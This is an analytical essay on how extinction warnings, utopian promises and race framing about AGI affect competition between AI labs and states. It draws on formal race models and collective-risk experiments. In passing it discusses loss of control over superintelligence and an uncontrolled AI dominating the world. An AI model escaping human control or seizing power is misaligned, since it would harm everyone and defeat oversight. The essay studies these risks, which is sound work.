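# How existential-risk and utopian rhetoric about AGI affects competition between labs and states

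## The claim, its terms and what would count as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of them. Labs, the companies and institutes that build the most capable AI models, compete to build both, and some politicians want their own country's labs to succeed first. In much of the public talk about AGI, people claim that it might end humanity, or that it might end disease and scarcity. Some critics think such talk makes the competition worse, because people who believe everything depends on a technology will hurry to control it. Others think it could give rivals a reason to hold back together.

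Examples of each kind of statement appeared in late summer 2026. On September 9 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reprints his post. A month earlier Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had published a hopeful essay on "the path to a positive AI future", in which he also wrote of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". President Donald Trump proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Zuckerberg and Trump as voices in an American narrative about an AI race.

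Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made all three kinds of statement. In September 2026 he warned of "two ways AI progress could go very badly", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. In October a critical article, Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026), summarized his message as accepting some bad things for the sake of AI's benefits. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* finds that the early writings of Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, show a conviction that the winner takes all and that the real threat is an adversary reaching AGI first. Altman combined a warning with a smaller promise in an old remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*: AI will most likely bring the end of the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

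### Three kinds of talk

Rhetoric means public statements meant to persuade, whether true or false, so calling Hubinger's post rhetoric is not a judgment about whether its 10% figure is right. Existential-risk rhetoric means statements that AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control. It doesn't include warnings about lost jobs or biased software. Utopian rhetoric means statements that AGI will bring abundance, cures or lasting freedom. Race framing means describing AI development as a contest that one company or country must win.

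Each occurs without the others. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, says it expects "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. If that is right, nobody gains by building it first. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", a fragment quoted in a Lawfare article that disputes it. A person can agree with the plan without fearing extinction. Utopian rhetoric can even be tied to slowing down. The scenario *AI 2027*, as Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* recounts it, ends in a wonderful future if the developers slow down and in domination by AI if they race.

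Using the word "race" is weak evidence that a speaker is urging someone to win it, because people who condemn the race use the word too. Jacob Coxon, for example, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused that company and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

These kinds of rhetoric do influence one another, though. A warning can lead people who never believed it to describe AI development as a race. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* explains why people who fear unaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) came to speak of a race. If a careless company could destroy the world, a careful one has a motive to solve the safety problem and reach the dangerous threshold first. Other people then picked up the phrase "AI race" without the assumptions behind it.

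### Two chains from the same words

A 2023 editorial, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, puts the critics' claim plainly. The image of an all-powerful machine "fuels competition between nations", encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Spelled out, the claim is a chain with three links:

1. The talk raises what companies and governments believe to be at stake.
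2. Higher believed stakes make it seem more urgent to be first.
3. Urgency lowers what they spend on caution, whether in money, in months of testing or in rules they would otherwise accept.

Any of these links can fail. The first fails if nobody important believes the rhetoric, and Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will tend to dismiss it as science fiction.

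The second link does not hold automatically, because high stakes alone don't make hurrying worthwhile. That depends on how much better it is to come first than second. If everyone dies whoever builds AGI, the stakes are enormous but the gap between first and second is zero. If AGI's benefits would spread quickly to everyone, the gap is small. It looks huge only to those who also believe that the first to arrive could dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, and whether AI could confer one is in dispute. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that this belief has taken hold in Washington. People can also hurry when it does them no good, which Katja Grace illustrates in *AI as a Trojan horse race* by imagining champions playing ferocious chess in a room where all the prizes are for checkers.

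An early statement of the third link, from a 2017 workshop that the AI research company GoodAI held on avoiding a race, is that "lengthy and tedious" safety work may stop being a priority once the race is on. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, thinks no AI arms race exists but still worries that rivals who perceive one will cut corners on testing. Politicians apply the same reasoning to regulation. Announcing a 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said that America would beat China by out-innovating it, and that "European-style regulations" were no way to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes Cruz, calls this trade the "Regulation Sacrifice". Cruz's statement connects race framing to lighter regulation but does not mention extinction or utopia, so it supports the end of the chain without testing the beginning.

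The rival chain starts from the same rhetoric. It convinces people on all sides that they share a danger, which makes agreement possible. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack the project before it finishes. Superintelligence would also have to improve extremely fast to confer that advantage, and its makers are most likely to lose control of it when it is improving fast. The assumptions that seem to make a race necessary therefore also make it disastrous for the racers. They conclude that states face a problem of trust, in which each would prefer to hold back if the other did too.

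This chain works only if both sides hold the belief and each knows that the other does. Smith's essay is mostly about that requirement. The warnings of September 2026 came from Americans, and Smith argues that somebody has to make China "properly scared" as well. The chain also requires a way to check that the other party is keeping its word, which talk cannot provide.

Both chains begin with warnings raising the believed stakes, so proof of that step doesn't favour either one. They differ in what people come to fear. A minister who fears AGI itself has a reason to talk to Beijing, while one who fears China's AGI has a reason to build faster. The same speech can raise both fears in different listeners, or in one listener in different moods.

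Critics of existential-risk rhetoric also make different complaints. *Nature*'s editorial expects doomsday talk to weaken the case for regulation. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* objects that governments have responded to such talk by setting up task forces and drafting risk templates for hypothetical systems while neglecting present harms such as algorithmic surveillance. On that account, the talk did make governments more cautious, but about the wrong harms. The two complaints can both be true of different governments, but a single episode can't easily support both.

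### How words could start a race

An older idea, the security dilemma, explains how talk might bring about the thing it describes. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another and provoke a response. The first state sees that response as proof that it was right to worry, and takes further steps. *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay on the good that powerful AI could do, calls for "robust military superiority" for democracies, a phrase that *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* highlights. Amodei may mean protection, but a Chinese planner has good reason to see a threat. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for not considering the security dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that most of the dangers of racing arise even if only the adversary races, but that a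 country's own conduct affects how likely the adversary is to do so.

A self-fulfilling belief begins false and becomes true because people act on it. If American officials wrongly believe that China is racing toward AGI and start racing themselves, China may start too. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a 2026 Cambridge University anthology share this worry, and think the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can come true. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, notes that "it is easy to win a race when only one side is racing", and asks what the winner would do next, with the losers now alarmed and a year or two behind.

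Better information can correct a false belief, but a security dilemma can persist even when each side knows exactly what weapons the other has now, because each worries about what the other will do later.

### Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on race talk

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh treated talk of an AI race as a hazard in its own right. They distinguished three dangers that people usually treat as one.

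One risk arises from the talk alone, even with no race under way. A government that thinks it is in a race may make worse decisions at home even if its supposed opponent is pursuing something else. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on the paper, describes developers who come to see ethical considerations as impediments and remove them. Chatham House (2023) describes a subtler version, in which states keep their ethical principles but value them only as a means of getting ahead.

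The rhetoric could also start a real race. In such a race, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh expect competitors to cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of conflict to rise. This harm depends on how others respond, which makes it harder to predict than domestic harm and probably worse.

The last danger is that a race could give one group power over everyone else, even without an accident or a war. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a change from anarchy among states to hierarchy, and add that a superintelligence outside human control might end up on top. Caution during the race does nothing to prevent this, because a perfectly safe system in the hands of a single government would still leave the rest of the world at that government's mercy.

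Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose framing the effort to build powerful AI in other ways that encourage collaboration and responsible progress, and they give the research community a role in spreading these framings. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 slides, *AGI: Racing and Cooperating*, are more specific, sketching a cooperative global venture with models for a joint AGI project and for an agreement to distribute the benefits worldwide. An agreement on benefits would directly address the second step in the critics' argument by shrinking the gap between first and second place. Changing the vocabulary alone seems a weaker remedy, which would help most with the first danger and least with the third.

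The paper is about race framing. It does not establish that warnings of extinction or promises of plenty produce that framing, which is the more contentious part of the claim. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also grant that the rhetoric reflects real changes, since labs were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced ambitions for global leadership. If the rhetoric partly describes a contest already under way, finding the two together is weak evidence that the rhetoric caused the contest.

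### Separating words from other causes

Other explanations for the competition are also strong. A lab that expects enormous revenue from AGI would hurry even if nobody mentioned existential risk, and two great powers with a dispute over Taiwan would compete over any important technology. New capabilities are the hardest explanation to separate from the rhetoric, because they can cause both the rhetoric and the hurry. One alarming model can prompt a warning, a funding round and a Senate hearing in the same month without any of these causing the others.

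Timing provides weak evidence that rhetoric affects behaviour. If a lab or ministry changes course after a speech, and the technology didn't change in that period, the speech is a more plausible cause. Comparing governments provides stronger evidence, because two that face the same models but hear different claims about them should behave differently if the rhetoric matters. Randomised experiments make this kind of comparison cleanly by giving similar people different messages, but the participants are rarely leaders of labs or governments.

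Records of what people said in private are better evidence of their motives than their speeches. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a January 2025 passage in which two Axios reporters described their background conversations with senior Biden officials. The officials raised ethics, misinformation and job loss, but every decision came back to keeping China from getting ahead. The reporters did not list extinction among the officials' concerns. If they heard correctly, these officials were motivated by rivalry, and existential-risk rhetoric had little to do with it.

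*The three main doctrines* also quotes the charge that many promoters of the race story profit from it, through investments and permissive rules. Profit would give them a motive to promote the story, but it wouldn't show whether anyone acted on what they said. The informative cases are those where a company's statements conflict with its financial interests, as when it warns of a danger and then gives up something valuable. This is one reason the AI companies' calls in late 2026 to slow down, including a September essay by Amodei, matter to the argument.

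Borrowed language is also evidence that a belief has spread. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The wording suggests that the commission had adopted a belief from the AI world. But a recommendation doesn't show that the government funded such a program, let alone that anyone skipped a safety test.

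Four questions apply to any episode: who said what to whom, what beliefs changed, what people then did, and what else could explain their actions.

On September 9, 2026, Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, publicly warned that two labs were gambling with everyone's lives. The copy of the post that Smith reprints shows 170 million views, but view counts don't measure whether readers changed their beliefs. Trump had framed AI as a race more than a year before the post. In 2025 he rescinded the previous president's AI order and ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His remarks on the need to win, which newspapers were quoting within a week of the post, therefore don't show that the warning prompted his race framing, though a critic of doomsday talk might read them that way.

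## What higher stakes do to safety in models of a race

Formal models of a race assign numbers to how much better it is to come first than second and to how bad a disaster would be for everyone. They show what would follow if competitors had certain aims and knowledge, not what labs or governments actually do. Many of them build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016.

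In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which covers its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

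A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad a rival's safe victory is for the team. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given the others' choices, an outcome game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Teams might reach it gradually, each cutting precautions a little in response to the others until none gains by cutting further.

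### Why a narrow lead buys little safety

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d. A lead of 0.1 therefore means that the follower has to give up a tenth of the whole safety scale, relative to the leader, in order to win. The follower compares two payoffs:

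- If it overtakes, it succeeds with a probability just under s − d, and success is worth 1. Its expected payoff is about s − d.
- If it stands aside, the leader succeeds with probability s, and that is worth 1 − e to the follower. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).

The follower does better by overtaking when s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. So the leader can deter the follower only if its own safety is at most d/e. The leader wants the most safety that still lets it win, so it chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1.

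With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and accepts a 75% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level and expected payoff just below 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would expect from staying behind. Both teams would do better if the follower could commit to staying behind, because the leader could then be completely safe. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 1 and the follower's from 0.15 to 0.6, but the follower has no way to make that commitment.

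Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average chance of disaster when capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

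| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Giving skill more weight always reduces the danger, and so does reducing enmity. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks under those conditions and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

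In the model, risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a result that surprised the authors. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on the enmity between teams and on how much skill matters, because the two kinds of knowledge cause risk in different ways. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but it can win only if all its rivals are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind.

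### What talk about the stakes changes

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as fixed and don't discuss rhetoric, so the following inference from their model about the effects of rhetoric is not one of their findings.

Let W be the value a team puts on winning, L the value it puts on a rival's safe win, and D the value it puts on disaster. In the original model winning is worth 1 and disaster 0. To put W, L and D on that scale, subtract D from each and divide by W − D. A rival's safe win is then worth (L − D)/(W − D), which has to equal 1 − e. Rearranging gives

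e = (W − L)/(W − D).

So enmity is the gap between first and second place, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. The table applies this to a leader who is 0.1 ahead.

| What the teams believe | W | L | D | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| A rival's win would be terrible | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Disaster would be far worse than assumed | 100 | 60 | −300 | 0.1 | 1 |
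| Both of these fears | 100 | 0 | −300 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Winning brings abundance to the winner | 1,000 | 60 | 0 | 0.94 | about 0.11 |
| Winning brings abundance to everyone | 1,000 | 960 | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |

Fear of disaster raises safety, because a follower who overtakes has to accept a greater chance of disaster. Fear of the rival lowers safety, so if people acquire both fears together, the result depends on their relative size. In the table, the leader ends up somewhat safer than at the start, but disaster would have to be valued at −900 rather than −300 for fear of it to cancel the fear of the rival completely.

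Promises of abundance lower safety if the winner keeps the abundance, and raise it if the loser gets nearly as much. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study arrangements for sharing the winner's gains. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Utopian rhetoric about the size of the market could push an industry past that point if investors believe it.

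Multiplying W, L and D all by ten does not change enmity, so talk that makes every outcome of AGI sound ten times more important has no effect on safety in this model. Such talk reduces safety only if it widens the gap between first and second place relative to the gap between winning and disaster.

Doomsday talk can do such harm if it persuades people that a rival's AGI would itself be an existential catastrophe, perhaps because they expect permanent tyranny. Losing the race is then as bad as a disaster (L equals D), so enmity is 1 and the leader's safety stays at 0.1 however terrible the disaster is. Describing extinction and conquest as equally bad therefore stops the fear of extinction from restraining the racers.

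The effect of a warning also depends on who hears it. The limit d/e comes from the follower's comparison, so the enmity in it is the follower's. If a warning frightens only the leader, the leader would like to be safer but would lose its lead if it did so, so the follower has to be frightened too.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) write in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity can come from existing rivalry between states or from a technology that would give the winner so much power that losing is dangerous. They presume that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. Race framing mostly adds to the sense of rivalry. Claims that AGI will bring a decisive strategic advantage make losing look more dangerous, and could raise enmity even between countries on fairly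 good terms.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

The same ratio appears in a newer model of states that must either pause or race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of superintelligence and that pausing carries none. They measure the harm from that disaster relative to the benefit of a safe win, and allow the harm to exceed the benefit.

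For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds. If the disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other races. In between, each prefers to pause if it trusts the other to do so, which makes the contest an assurance game. In terms of enmity, both states race above 0.39, both pause below 0.10, and their choices depend on trust in between. The table's case in which teams have both fears has an enmity of 0.25, so it falls in the middle range.

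These thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if a safe loser keeps 30% of the value of winning. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also lowers them, because a state that sprints is less sure of winning. Confident predictions that AGI is coming therefore make restraint harder in this model, even when they come with a warning.

In an unequal race, the leader may be frightened enough to pause while a state behind it sees a chance to overtake and races. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". A warning that both states believe can cause it if the warning is strong enough to stop the leader but not the state behind it.

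### Luck and time

In the original model the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues make winning partly a matter of luck. Decisiveness is their term for how reliably a small performance advantage leads to victory. When decisiveness is extreme, their model reproduces the d/e rule. When it is lower, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, and states are more careful. Raising the average harm from a disaster never reduces safety in their model and can increase it, which agrees with the effect of a larger D in the extension above.

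They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add risk, because states that expect such progress will probably see the race as decisive. Their 2023 example was excitement about language models and the imminent arrival of human-level AI, when surveyed experts thought it was decades away. Progress since then has made this a poor example of hype, but the mechanism depends on what states believe, so correct predictions can add risk too.

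Another simplification is that teams choose once. In practice, a lab decides again with every new model and can wait to see what others do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over many periods. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker but better-understood one, or wait. As in the simpler model, higher enmity never lowers the risk.

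A more dangerous technology can lower the overall risk of disaster by making states more cautious. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if a single attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing disaster. Just above 17%, the laggard starts to hold back, and above about 20%, the leader waits too, until the laggard catches up or one of them masters the technology. The overall risk drops at each of these thresholds. Conversely, a modest safety improvement can raise the overall risk by tempting states to deploy. Premature reassurance could do the same, since states act on how dangerous they think the technology is.

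In this model, a close race can also be safer than an unequal one, whereas under the d/e rule a tie leaves no safety at all. If enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology still has a decent chance of winning, the laggard gambles while it is behind and becomes more cautious once it catches up. If it has little chance of winning, it waits.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy more successful strategies. Careless developers work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. If carelessness makes them 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, a group of careless developers gains 1.5 times as much as a careful group when no setback occurs. The group therefore does better with caution once the risk of a setback exceeds one in three. But carelessness still spreads at any risk below 78%, because a careless developer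 takes the whole prize from a careful one.

Rules that enforce caution help only when the risk is between one in three and 78%. Below that range they hold back useful progress, and above it developers are careful anyway. When the prize is far off, the steady gains from each step count for more and careful strategies do better, although the paper recommends encouraging risk-taking under some conditions. A campaign for regulation can therefore be justified in one race but not in another. The developers in the model learn by copying success, so a warning about something that has never happened would affect them only if it led to rules.

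*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of it, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level cannot sustain joint restraint. If it is high, only pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that the firms slow down so that safety can keep up. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are possible, and the firms' expectations of each other can decide which occurs. Talk might matter most in this middle range, since it could change expectations without changing any payoff.

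Restraint by a single lab accomplishes less than a rule that applies to all of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison is more informative than either figure alone. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but not to the same pace.

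In Gan's model, labs hurry both because they compete for a commercial prize and because each counts only part of the danger its speed creates. Removing the competition first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% if the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%. Competition's share is smaller if it is removed second. Averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% with the 25% starting chance. The prize therefore matters a great deal in the model, but a lab that didn't care about winning would still go too fast.

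Some models have no prize reserved for the first to finish. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, but that firms may also delay to learn from a rival's experiments. If firms can benefit in this way from going second, language about a single winner overstates the reason to hurry.

### What rivals know about each other

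Race framing usually includes claims about who is ahead. In the original model this information could be dangerous, because two teams that learn they are nearly level will cut safety to almost nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that an opposite effect can outweigh this one, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less. In their main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races.

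They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He meant to discourage the Americans, but nobody could check the claim, and the United States built missiles quickly because it believed it was behind. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. According to the authors, a credible disclosure of the true numbers might have prevented the race.

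Visibility has a further benefit once competitors can respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Their *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that must decide when to stop for good. A firm is more willing to stop if it knows its rival will see it stop, though each would prefer to stop second. In a version where each firm suspects the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small when trust in the rival's rationality is high. Rhetoric that portrays a rival as a fanatic can weaken that trust, even if it doesn't change anyone's view of the prize or the danger.

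Sharing discoveries has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. If labs published every finding immediately, none could gain a lead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace they would set if they coordinated. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. Such a pact can sustain itself, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two falls within a limited range.

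### Players who disagree about the danger

The discussion so far leaves out a common belief among people who build AI that their own system would be safer than a rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows how that belief can reverse the effect of fear.

Tan starts with two equally careful players who each decide whether to deploy AGI or let the other do it. A disaster would hurt both equally. Each player therefore expects the same harm from disaster whether it leads or follows, so making the disaster worse does not deter either from deploying. The result is what Tan calls a "suicide region", where a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys. The region grows as the disaster gets worse.

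In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a worse disaster does deter risk-taking, because a follower can overtake the leader only by being less safe. In Tan's model, the chance of success depends on how long safety research has gone on, regardless of who deploys. The models differ on whether winning requires taking more risk than the rival would have taken. The timing of the players' choice also matters. Tan contrasts these results with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and a severe enough disaster turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, whereas Tan's players assume that the rival is already racing.

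Now suppose each player believes that it is the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong. Deploying first then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of success. If a player puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 60%, the premium is 60 when the loss would be 300, and 600 when the loss would be 3,000. The players who most fear catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

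Another small extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model shows when distrust has this effect. Suppose the follower thinks the leader's real chance of success is only 80% of what its precautions suggest. The same derivation then implies that the leader can deter the follower only if s is at most d/(0.2 + 0.8e). In the earlier case where disaster was worth −300 and a rival's win 60, the leader's safety falls from 1 to about 0.36. Safety can't rise above 0.5, however frightening the disaster becomes, because above that level the follower thinks overtaking would make the world safer. Warning people that AI could kill everyone is counterproductive if they also hear that the other side is reckless.

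Tan finds the model consistent with events in 2024 and 2025, when the race between China and the United States accelerated while experts warned of the dangers. This is weak support for the model, since more capable AI could explain both the acceleration and the warnings.

### Warnings that correct a mistake

In the examples so far, warnings have changed how bad people think a disaster would be, or whom they trust to avoid it. Warnings can also change how likely people think a disaster is. Armstrong and colleagues leave this out, because the teams in their model know exactly how much risk comes with each level of precaution.

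Suppose instead that both teams think the chance of disaster is four-fifths of its true value. The same comparison of payoffs then limits the leader's safety to d/e − 0.25 or d, whichever is higher. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.25, safety falls from 0.4 to 0.15, and the true chance of disaster rises from 60% to 85%. With the same lead and enmity of 0.1, the mistake raises the chance of disaster from zero to 25%. An accurate warning that both teams believed would undo this without reducing their enmity or their desire to win.

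This is probably the best argument in these models for speaking plainly about existential risk, and it depends on the warning being true. An exaggerated warning would also raise safety in these models, but it would delay benefits to people. How much labs and governments underrate the danger is disputed. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

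Only 17% of those experts agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The statement combines two complaints, so some may have rejected it because they think safety work slows progress but is worth the delay. But if many doubt that it slows progress at all, they doubt the assumption behind the score c − s. Where precautions make a product better or help it reach customers, a lab can be safer without falling behind, and the pressure to cut precautions is weaker than in the models.

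### Teams made up of many people

Each team in these models acts on a single set of values. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states don't, and give the example of an American governing party, which faces a presidential election every four years. A president could believe a warning about the next decade and still care more about the next election.

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of AGI, after its two leaders resigned. Tan cites labs' closing of safety teams as evidence that they trade safety for speed. The episode also suggests that a lab's priorities might change with its staff. If the people who take a warning most seriously leave, those who remain may be less cautious on average than the whole staff was before the warning, even if the warning made each of them more careful.

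Warnings about AGI can also increase the number of teams in the race. Someone who hears one and concludes that a careful company should build AGI first may found such a company. In Gan's model, each additional lab gives the others a stronger reason to hurry. The new lab would have to be careful enough, or influence its rivals enough, to offset that added pressure.

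## Experiments on how people respond to talk of catastrophe and of a race

In race models, competitors weigh fear against ambition and act on the result. Experimenters can check whether people behave this way by paying volunteers to play games with a built-in disaster, or by showing them different messages about AI and asking what they think. Most of these studies test only one step on the path from a speech to a neglected safety test, usually with students or online volunteers.

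### Games in which everyone can lose

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six, gave each student €40, and asked each group to pay a total of €120 into a common account over ten rounds. If a group fell short, its members might lose all the money they had kept. The researchers told the players the chance of that loss, which was 90%, 50% or 10%, and ran ten groups at each level.

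| Chance of losing everything | Groups that reached the target | Each player keeps if all pay equal shares | Each player can expect if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

If the chance of disaster is 10%, preventing it costs more than it is worth, and at 50% the players break even. Cooperation clearly pays only at 90%, and even then half the groups failed, mostly by a small amount. Those players knew the danger and had good reason to avoid it, but each could hope that someone else would make up the shortfall.

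The results suggest that a warning has little effect unless it makes restraint worth the sacrifice. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe could still be enough to persuade people. Milinski's players had to give up half of what they stood to lose, whereas a country that slowed AI down might give up a much smaller share of what a catastrophe would destroy. If the share were a twentieth, a 10% risk would justify slowing down, provided that doing so removed the risk. Promises of abundance weaken the case for restraint by making waiting seem a greater sacrifice.

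Milinski's players also knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe, and nobody knows this about AI. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how people cooperate when they don't know the threshold. Some groups of ten students knew that they needed 150 units to avoid a loss, while others knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. Groups that knew the threshold usually contributed enough to avoid the loss, even if they were unsure how large it would be. Cooperation collapsed in the groups that knew only the range.

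As a made-up example, suppose a catastrophe would cost each of ten players €15, and a unit of prevention costs €1. If the group knows it is one unit short, any player can avoid the €15 loss by buying that unit. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, an extra unit in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the buyer, so no player has a financial reason to buy it. Uncertainty about the threshold has turned a problem of trust into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do.

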